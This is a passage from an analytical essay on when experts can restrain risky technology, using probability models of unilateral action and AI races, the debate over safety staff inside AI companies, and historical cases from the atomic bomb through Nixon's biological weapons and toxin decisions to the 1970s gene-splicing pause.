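If an expert ensures that one of the companies never releases the product, the chance that any of them does falls to 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34. By Dahl's measure, the expert changes that company's probability of release by 0.1 but the probability that anyone releases the product by only about 0.07.

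Lowering all five companies' probabilities from 0.1 to 0.08 would do as much good as stopping one of them outright. This favours work that affects every company a little, such as helping to write a regulation, over work that affects one company a lot.

The comparison assumes that a single release does all the damage, as it might if the product helped people make a pandemic virus. If each release instead does separate damage, the expected number of releases falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so stopping one company prevents a fifth of the harm.

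The other companies may also react. If they take on the customers the cautious company gave up, and their probabilities rise from 0.1 to 0.125, the chance of at least one release goes back up to 41%. If the cautious company instead sets an example and the others' probabilities fall to 0.05, the chance drops to 19%. So the competitors' reaction could matter more than the original decision. Nobody has measured how AI companies respond to a competitor's restraint, which might make them more cautious in some cases and less cautious in others.

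Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the same arithmetic causes trouble even if every decision-maker wants only the common good. Each estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is

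1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For example, suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. Because the action goes ahead if even the most optimistic person favors it, the chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and about 58% with five.

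Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation be less willing to act alone. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 1, whereas a single decision-maker could act on any positive estimate. An expert who can't stop a release might persuade managers to apply the same caution by pointing out that several other companies could have released a similar product and chose not to. That is evidence that the product is more dangerous than it looks from inside the company, unless the others held back for commercial reasons.

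The unilateralist's curse also applies to experts who can block a release. If five reviewers each have a veto, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a safe and useful product as dangerous, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 41%. Adding vetoes therefore makes harmful releases less likely but also stops more good ones.

Whistleblowers and scientists who reveal secrets also act unilaterally. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and according to Bostrom and colleagues this set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. One critical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, observes that people sometimes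 invoke the curse to keep someone else from doing something. The mathematics doesn't show that acting alone is usually bad. If an action is valuable, it is more likely to happen when more people are able to take it.

### Races

Competition may also make companies less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first and avoids disaster with probability s. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, so a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, for teams that don't mind who succeeds, to 1, for teams that think a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

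In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of another team is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = μ / (en),

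or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Persuading one of the five to drop out would lower it only to 75%, while halving the enmity (e) among all five would lower it to 60%. In this model, an adviser who gets competitors to trust each other can reduce the risk more than one who persuades a team to drop out.

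Dropping out can even raise the chance of disaster. If teams know their own capabilities but nobody else's, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

The model can also inform an expert's choice of team. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5, its safety level is 0.5. An expert who adds 0.1 to the leader's capability raises that level to 0.6, because a larger lead lets the team take more precautions. If the expert joined the second-place team instead, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.4. This supports the common argument that people who worry about AI should help a responsible company stay ahead. It also implies that the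 same people would make things worse by joining a company that is catching up.

Armstrong and colleagues' model omits some of what an expert might hope to change. In the model, all the teams agree on how dangerous it is to cut corners, so an expert can't influence a team by convincing it that the danger is greater than it thought. The model also omits timing, although an expert who strengthens the leader may cause a dangerous system to arrive months earlier. Nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies, or how much time they save by taking fewer precautions.

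### The dispute over joining AI companies

People who fear AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build the most capable models. In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a pessimistic case in *Ten people on the inside*. A company in a hurry claims to care about AI risk without acting on it, but ten of its employees take seriously the danger that its models will act against human wishes. They have so little influence that the company will tolerate them only while that is easier than firing them. Their proposals must therefore be cheap and must not make other people's work harder. Shlegeris still thinks these ten people could reduce the risk substantially.

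Shlegeris imagined these ten people getting 3% of the company's computing budget, and in several replies, commenters called this far too generous. One commenter with experience at Google started from 1%, because ten people would be about 1% of the researchers, then lowered the figure to 0.3% because the company would value their work less than other research. The difference matters in the bargaining example. If the company spends $5 billion a year on computing, 3% comes to $15 million per person and 0.3% to $1.5 million. A company might pay $1.5 million to avoid losing someone, but would be unlikely to pay $15 million. The argument for 3% was that some of the work would also be useful to the company, lowering the real cost. The commenter who proposed 0.3% thought even that would be enough for useful safety work.

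The same commenter's more serious objection was that almost anything useful affects someone else's work. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it. Another commenter pointed out that a company may keep information in silos, so safety staff would have to ask each risky project to audit itself. This makes the expert less likely to know enough to propose anything, so the expert would have little of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even under a manager who wanted to listen.

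Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) explains when a threat to quit works well. If employees negotiate directly, the company concedes changes up to some total cost. The employees can choose the changes that reduce risk the most for that cost, and check that the company follows through. Pressure works much less well when it comes from people with different beliefs, including colleagues who haven't thought much about the issue. The company then does whatever satisfies those people most cheaply, which may do little for safety. So adding more objectors could help less than one would expect, unless they agree on what to ask for.

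The essay's author still thinks a few insiders using cheap methods could matter, but is now "less into this theory of change" and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. This shift seems right if the ten people have as little bargaining power as the replies suggest.

Critics of joining argue that safety work inside these companies does more harm than good. It can make products more useful and so speed up development, and it can make a reckless company look responsible to regulators and recruits. In the five-company example, even small side effects could cancel the benefit. If an insider lowers their own company's chance of a dangerous release from 10% to 8%, the chance that at least one of the five companies makes such a release falls from about 41% to 39.6%. If the insider's work also raises each of the other four companies' chances from 10% to 10.5%, perhaps because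 they copy it and move faster, the whole benefit disappears. But if the others adopt only the precautions, their risk falls too and the benefit grows. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people who argue about them mostly rely on their impressions of particular companies.

The first argument for joining is that the company would often otherwise give the post to someone who worries less. Insiders also see unreleased models and can report wrongdoing that outsiders would never hear about. These advantages depend on the post. One more applicant changes little if a company has a fixed number of safety jobs and many equally worried applicants, but the same person could matter a great deal if the company would otherwise leave the job empty or give it to someone indifferent.

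Similarly, Shlegeris usually advises people not to quit a company with very few safety staff, although this depends on their skills. He doesn't apply this advice to Anthropic, where many others would try to do the same work. He also says that most of the people he has talked to who left AI companies over insufficient caution left because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, rather than to protest. If managers also see resignations this way, they have little reason to change a policy to prevent the next one.

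## Scientists advising the US government on weapons, 1945 to 1969

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. In the summer of 1945 some of them tried and failed to change how the government would use the bomb. In 1949 a committee of eminent scientists advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead. Twenty years later a Harvard biologist urged the White House to give up biological weapons and then toxins, and President Nixon gave up both.

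The government has since released many of the documents behind these decisions. Readers can use them to work out who had access to the president, when the advice arrived, what officials had already decided and what the president wanted.

### The atomic bomb, 1945

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton reported this to the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. A group there under James Franck began to study the question only after his report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The group hoped to influence the committee but finished its work on 11 June, ten days after the committee reached its conclusion.

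*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, mostly on grounds of national interest. It said secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940. A larger stockpile wouldn't protect the country either, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. The remaining option was international control, which required trust that a surprise attack would destroy. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved.

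The Franck Report argued that if international control was hopeless, the United States should wait even longer to reveal the bomb, because the arms race would start the morning after the first demonstration. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This estimate was accurate, as the first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

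Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Compton had attached a note in which he complained that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. An aide falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town. Franck left the report with an assistant, and nobody knows whether Stimson read it.

Other scientists did have access, through the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel of four physicists: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that fellow scientists disagreed about a demonstration. They could think of none likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

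The panel's endorsement of military use probably had little effect on the government's decision, because the Interim Committee had recommended it two weeks earlier. The panel also asked the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, which was not already in the plan. Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The panel might have had more influence if it had objected. If its four members, all leading physicists on the project, had called for a demonstration, they would have been much harder to ignore than Franck and might have reopened the question.

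In July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists on what to do with the bomb.

| Option | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
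| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Either side could cite this result as support. About 61% chose an option involving some kind of military attack on Japan, but 85% chose something other than simply using the bomb to greatest effect. The most popular option was ambiguous, because a "military demonstration" could mean bombing an empty bay or a naval base. The project's scientists weren't an epistemic community with an agreed policy aim, so officials could find scientific support for either course.

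Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the programme, tried to bypass the War Department. In the spring he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, who refused to show it to Truman. Szilard then wrote a petition to the president, arguing that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the United States had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. Sixty-nine people signed the circulated version in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, the programme's site in Tennessee.

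The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how the petition failed to reach Stimson or Truman before Hiroshima. Military authorities stopped it at Oak Ridge on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller decided not to circulate it. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy. Groves held it until August, and Stimson's assistant then filed it.

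The Chicago scientists clearly could not get their petition to Truman, but it might not have changed much if they had. Truman wanted to end the war quickly, his incoming secretary of state had already rejected Szilard's argument, and the official scientific advisers had endorsed military use. The petition would have had to outweigh all of that within a few weeks. Groves may have tried to keep it from Truman because he feared it would work, but either his dislike of Szilard or his worry about secrecy would also explain his efforts.

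### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

After the Soviet test, some American scientists and politicians called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use such a bomb to ignite a form of hydrogen, and its designers could make it as powerful as they liked by adding more fuel.

This time the scientists had nearly everything that Franck's group had lacked. The General Advisory Committee was the official scientific panel of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, and the commission asked for the panel's opinion before anyone had decided. Before writing their report, members met a State Department official, an intelligence official and several senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Oppenheimer chaired the committee and Fermi belonged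 to it, so two of the four men who had endorsed using the bomb in 1945 were now advising on its successor.

In 1949 the General Advisory Committee considered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and none of the eight members present supported it. The committee thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It expected an explosion some hundreds of times as powerful as those of existing bombs, and doubted that smaller versions would be an economical alternative to existing weapons. In the same report, it recommended studying how to produce more material for ordinary atomic bombs and stepping up work on bombs for battlefield use.

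The members disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. They called it a possible "weapon of genocide" and argued that, if the Soviet Union built and used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing stockpile. Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned it in even stronger moral terms, as "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspections.

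A ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe during the 1949 meeting. He had signed the Franck Report in 1945, but he wrote to Oppenheimer before the meeting that he had been unable to conclude that the country should not go ahead.

Truman received the advice along with the commissioners' conflicting views. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, the commission's chairman, Lilienthal (1949), reported that he and two other commissioners opposed development, while Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly and build the weapon if that failed. He also warned Truman that Congress was about to act. Members of its atomic energy committee had come back from the laboratories enthusiastic, and several scientists had "become missionaries for the project". The physicist Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners opposed to the Super, pointed out that a decision to hold back would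 be easier to reverse than one to go ahead.

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. According to officials who were there, his last meeting on the subject took about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when his advisers said they could, he replied that the United States had no choice.

Truman's question was partly technical, and the experts' answers to that part gave him little reason to stop. The six-member majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would succeed within a decade. But the commissioners, including the three who opposed the weapon, told Truman that the Russians could probably build one about as quickly as the Americans. The scientists mainly disagreed with the conclusion that the United States therefore had to build it. That conclusion was a judgement about deterrence, allies and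 public opinion. The physicists had little authority on these matters because Truman had no particular reason to think they knew more about them than the generals, diplomats and senators he could also consult.

In *The Advisors* (1976), the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, assessed the advice against developing the hydrogen bomb by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened if Truman had followed it. The United States tested a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb of about 400 kilotons in August 1953, and a true equivalent of the American design only in November 1955. York supposed that the United States would have waited until the 1953 test to start developing the weapon in earnest. In the most likely case, it would still have had the weapon at about the same time as the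 Soviet Union or earlier. In the worst plausible case, it would have had the weapon a little later, and in the meantime would have had a large stockpile of ordinary atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design tested in 1952.

York concluded that the committee had been right. His argument is fairly convincing because it doesn't require Stalin to have shown any restraint. This matters because the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness. But York knew how quickly the Soviet programme had moved, which nobody in Washington knew in January 1950. A president who thought there was even a modest chance of a Soviet hydrogen bomb by 1952 could reasonably have rejected the advice. York's test also doesn't measure influence, since the official committee gave sound advice on time and still didn't change the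 decision.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Strauss later became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and in December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges dealt mostly with his past associations with Communists, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-member board found that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June the commission upheld the result by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting. It cited Oppenheimer's character and associations rather than his opinions about the weapon. He never advised the government on secret matters again. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the commission's decision.

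Oppenheimer was punished only partly for giving unwelcome advice, though accounts of the case often give that as the only reason. He had also admitted lying to security officers during the war, and he and Strauss disliked each other. Other members of the 1949 committee did well. Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as its chairman, and Lee DuBridge, who had signed the majority's statement, became Nixon's science adviser. Szilard's less famous supporters may have suffered more for their dissent. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers of his petition could continue in weapons work after the war. Many couldn't get a clearance, though others didn't want to do the work.

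An adviser in 1955 couldn't have known how much Oppenheimer's advice had to do with his losing his security clearance, so it was safest to be careful about opposing a weapon that powerful people wanted. If advisers did hold back for this reason, historians would have little way of knowing.

### Biological weapons, 1966 to 1969

By the late 1960s the US Army had a factory in Arkansas, Pine Bluff Arsenal, for producing biological agents and loading them into bombs and spray tanks. The National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* lists two lethal agents for use against people (anthrax and tularemia), three meant to make people ill, and two crop diseases.

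Scientists had already tried to restrict biological weapons under President Johnson. In December 1966 his science adviser, Donald Hornig, told him that the President's Science Advisory Committee wanted the United States to promise publicly not to use them first. The committee considered the risks very large and couldn't think of a scenario in which the weapons had significant military value. The secretary of defense and the under secretary of state agreed that a clearer public position would help. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the memos.

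In February 1967 a group of scientists delivered a petition with more than 5,000 signatures, including 127 from members of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked for a policy review, a promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first, and an end to the use of herbicides and tear gas as weapons in Vietnam. Hornig sent Johnson a memo with two actions to approve or reject, and Johnson marked neither. His staff drafted a statement in March, but the Joint Chiefs objected, the secretary of defense advised against issuing one at that time, and Johnson took no action.

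Mauroni, who directed an Air Force centre on unconventional weapons, thinks the science advisers exaggerated. He doubts that they seriously evaluated the existing weapons, and notes that military tests were showing these could cover large areas. If he is right, the advisers' technical case was weaker than it looked, and it is harder to explain the president's later decision as deference to better information.

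The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had been working against these weapons for years. He knew Henry Kissinger, a Harvard colleague who became Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969. That month Meselson declined a position in the new administration, as correspondence listed in the Meselson CBW Archive's *1969* shows. He therefore stayed outside the administration, free to publish and talk to Congress, but he also had access to the White House and sent papers there.

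Meselson briefed a closed session of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 30 April 1969, according to the introduction to his article in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. On the same day, Nixon's secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked Kissinger for a full review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of them to grow. Laird can't have been reacting to that briefing, although Meselson and other scientists had helped to create the criticism. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes Meselson's studies for Kissinger on the high risk and limited use of biological weapons, but adds that people inside the administration were already thinking along similar lines. In October, DuBridge told Kissinger that the president's science advisers had recommended giving up all offensive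 biological weapons and destroying the stockpile.

By the time the National Security Council met on 18 November, every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported limiting the biological weapons programme to defensive research, and Kissinger had recommended the same to Nixon. The Joint Chiefs' chairman, General Earle Wheeler, first asked to keep the stockpile, which he measured "in terms of pounds, not tons". He later said the military felt less strongly about biological weapons than chemical ones and would like a small defensive programme.

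Laird wanted to renounce biological weapons partly to save chemical ones. He told the meeting that people who opposed biological warfare also criticized chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence. The day before, he had told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) recorded Nixon's decision on 25 November, and its first item abolished the term "chemical and biological warfare", as Laird had wanted. Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept a stockpile of lethal chemical ones.

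Meselson was therefore arguing against weapons that hardly anyone involved wanted to defend. Nixon also had political reasons to give them up. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* mentions the intense criticism of herbicide use in Vietnam, and suggests that officials feared poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap way to counter the American nuclear arsenal. On this account, the renunciation was meant to persuade those countries that the weapons had little military value, even though secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. Nixon was pleased with the publicity, and the day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell White House staff that Johnson could never have achieved this.

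Johnson's science advisers asked him only to promise not to use biological weapons first, and several thousand scientists supported them, but he didn't act. Two years later, Nixon's science advisers asked him to give up the weapons altogether, and he agreed. The scientists' view of the weapons' military value had barely changed, and their influence can't have grown enough in that time to explain the difference. The bigger change was that the secretary of defense now wanted to get rid of the weapons, though the scientists' earlier work may have been part of the reason. Meselson probably made Nixon's decision of November 1969 somewhat more likely, but Nixon would probably have made it without him.

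### Toxins, 1970

Toxins are poisons made by living things. Botulinum toxin, for example, comes from a bacterium. Toxins can cause disease but can't reproduce or spread from person to person. Nixon's announcement left it unclear whether toxins counted as biological weapons, which he had given up, or as chemical weapons, which he had not.

Kissinger's staff started from the second view. In December 1969, staff member Michael Guhin told him that the extent of the toxin programme should depend on how useful toxins were as chemical weapons. The programme was small. According to Wampler, the stockpile consisted mainly of 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin, and the Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin deserved further research. In *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, Kissinger ordered a review, with a report due by 16 January.

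Meselson wrote to Kissinger on 20 January and enclosed his paper *What Policy for Toxins?* (1970). In it, he told the government to base its policy on what would serve its military needs, discourage other countries from building such weapons and protect the president's credibility, rather than on whether toxins were technically chemicals.

He assessed the military need for toxins by comparing them with the nerve agents the United States already had. Nerve agents act quickly and penetrate the skin, so enemy troops have to wear cumbersome suits. Toxins often act slowly, and a mask is enough to keep them out. He conceded that a smaller weight of a more poisonous toxin could replace the tens of tons of nerve agent an army might use in a day of chemical warfare in Europe. But the United States was using thousands of tons of munitions a day in Vietnam, so the weight saved would matter little.

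More cleverly, he argued that a weapon that can cover large areas cheaply is most useful to countries that can't afford huge quantities of ordinary munitions. The United States could afford them, so it stood to lose if toxin weapons became practical, and developing them would show other countries how to make them. He also quoted a *Washington Post* editorial of 9 January, which said that Nixon could hardly have renounced typhoid "only to embrace botulism".

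Officials narrowed the choice on toxins to three options. Option I would have kept open the use of toxins however they were made. Option II would have given up toxins made by biological processes but allowed those that chemists might later synthesise. Option III would have given up both and limited work to defence. The president's science adviser, DuBridge, recommended Option II in *Memorandum From the President’s Science Adviser (DuBridge)* (1970). He thought it would satisfy most critics because the military would no longer need its biological factory at Pine Bluff. He also thought Option III would achieve little more while restricting the Defense Department further.

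In his memo, DuBridge answered one of Meselson's arguments, perhaps unintentionally. Meselson had warned that a toxin programme would keep Pine Bluff in military use and prevent the United States from ending secret biological research. Option II would largely have avoided these problems, at least for production. The case for Option III therefore depended on Meselson's other points, that synthetic toxins could spread to other countries and that the public would think it absurd to ban a disease only when its cause came from a living organism.

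In February 1970, Nixon chose Option III, renouncing toxins whether made biologically or by chemical synthesis. The introduction to Statecraft's interview with Meselson, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, says that Nixon ended toxin research "because of one man".

The evidence that Meselson influenced Nixon is stronger for the toxin decision than for the 1969 decision. His paper went directly to Kissinger, who advised Nixon on the options, while officials were still working on them. Kissinger's staff had initially treated toxins as chemicals, and the president's science adviser wanted the weaker ban, but Nixon chose the policy Meselson wanted. If the military's low opinion of toxins had been the only reason for the decision, Option II would have been enough, because it gave up the entire stockpile and allowed only weapons that nobody had yet developed.

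But Meselson wasn't the only person recommending Option III. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Smith (1970), did too, and argued that the other two options could undermine Nixon's November announcement. The *Post* had made the same point in public before Meselson sent his paper. Nixon had enjoyed the praise for that announcement and had an obvious reason to protect it. Meselson plausibly raised the chance of Option III considerably, perhaps from one in three to two in three. Those figures are a guess, and someone who gave more weight to Smith's advice could reasonably estimate a much smaller effect.

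The stakes were also low, and Aghion and Tirole would expect a superior to defer in such cases. Synthetic toxin weapons didn't exist yet, and the Joint Chiefs mostly didn't want the existing programme. Even then, the government didn't fully carry out the decision. Wampler describes a 1975 Senate investigation that found the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order.

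### Comparing the cases

Oppenheimer and Fermi had high standing and official access in both 1945 and 1949. The government followed their 1945 advice on using the atomic bomb but rejected their 1949 advice on the hydrogen bomb. The obvious difference is that in 1945 they agreed with what officials already planned to do. This is a reason to doubt that access to the president gives scientists much influence by itself.

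The cases can't show whether access is necessary. Franck and Szilard had none and failed, but they would probably have failed even with it. Meselson had four advantages in 1970: direct access to Kissinger, good timing, a weapon with few defenders and a president with a reputation to protect. Losing any one of them might have changed the result, but the cases can't separate their effects because no other decision had exactly three of the four.

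All four decisions concern one country's weapons during a world war or the Cold War, and most of them are famous. They show that a well-placed committee can fail and that an outsider can plausibly matter, but not how often either happens. An adviser might talk a general out of a weapon before anyone writes a memo about it. If scientists have most of their influence at that stage, a study of presidential decisions will miss most of it, because a proposal reaches the president only after it has gained powerful supporters or caused a dispute that lower officials could not settle.

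## Research communities that limited a technology: gene splicing, ozone and mirror life

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb could only ask the president to hold back. In July 1974, eleven molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. As far as anyone knows, the experiments stopped, although no government had forbidden them. The same year, two chemists proposed that a family of widely used industrial gases was destroying the ozone layer, and thirteen years later governments agreed to cut production. Biologists are now trying to prevent mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, before anyone knows how to make it.

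### Epistemic communities

Political scientists often explain limits like these by the work of an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defines this as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

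- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about which policies would help
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy project, which they presumably pursue because they think it will make people better off

The process starts when officials face an unfamiliar technical problem and don't know what is in their country's interest. They can't work it out from raw data alone, so they look for people who can interpret it. The experts explain what causes what, and their explanations affect the options officials consider. Officials then delegate some of the work to the experts. If members of the community take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of how those bodies operate, and policy follows it. Officials in one country may then persuade those in another.

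Haas doesn't claim that experts can override powerful interests. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who planned the postwar monetary system and found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from "the political whirl".

Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's essay, but few of them checked whether the experts shared the four kinds of belief. Most used "epistemic community" for any group of experts who advise on policy. Under such a loose definition, almost any policy that experts supported will seem to confirm the theory.

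A more damaging criticism is that governments can choose the experts who suit them. Dunlop studied growth hormones for livestock and a hormone that increases milk production in cows. Experts in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side used its own experts to justify its policy. In South Africa, rival groups of experts disagreed fundamentally about AIDS and recommended radically different policies. In cases like these, the experts' advice doesn't explain why the government listened to one group and not the other.

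Experts may also adjust their views to be heard. Dunlop describes a group that refined its position to gain access to decision-makers before it had any visible role in policy, which makes later agreement between the group and decision-makers weaker evidence of influence. Researchers have also tended to study favourable cases. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticises the literature for consisting mostly of single case studies of scientists, and notes that one sceptic deliberately picked an easy test. Cross hypothesises that more cohesive communities have more influence.

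### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and put it into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Another biologist objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a simple way to copy spliced genes in bacteria, and other laboratories began asking for the materials.

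Scientists at a conference that summer wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee. The committee's letter, published in *Science* in July 1974, asked researchers to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signers admitted that nobody had demonstrated the risk they were worried about. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting.

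About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They disagreed about the danger. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued if somebody got hurt, which seems to have made them take the decision more seriously. The next day nearly everyone accepted a statement that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The precautions included using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

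The NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned a few kinds of experiment, and a researcher who broke the rules could lose funding. The NIH began to loosen them within three years, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and nobody had fallen ill. The researchers also badly wanted to get on with the work, so either the evidence or their own interests could explain the loosening.

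The researchers could stop the work because they controlled nearly everything it required. Only a few laboratories could do it, and the letter's signers included the inventors of the method. Cohen asked laboratories that wanted his DNA carrier to promise not to use it for some of the riskier experiments. Most American researchers depended on NIH grants, which other scientists reviewed. An academic who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the result, and so would have gained little by getting it first.

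Researchers also gave up little by stopping. The pause lasted seven months and covered a small part of biology, and nobody had a product to sell. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies, until 1976. Competition soon strained the rules. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

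The researchers' self-restraint may have saved them from harsher rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and the following year Congress considered several bills to regulate the field. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, though most companies said they would comply. The pause also did not restrain the Soviet Union, which was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons.

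This case fits only part of Haas's account. Members took official roles, and policy followed their advice. But the scientists raised the problem themselves; officials hadn't asked for their help with a puzzling problem. The scientists also shared a worry more than a belief about causes, and the pause didn't depend on persuading anyone in government. The signers probably had a large influence on the pause, since several laboratories were ready to go ahead and the letter is the obvious reason they didn't. They weren't trying to influence whether the world would use genetic engineering, and had almost no effect on that.

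### Ozone

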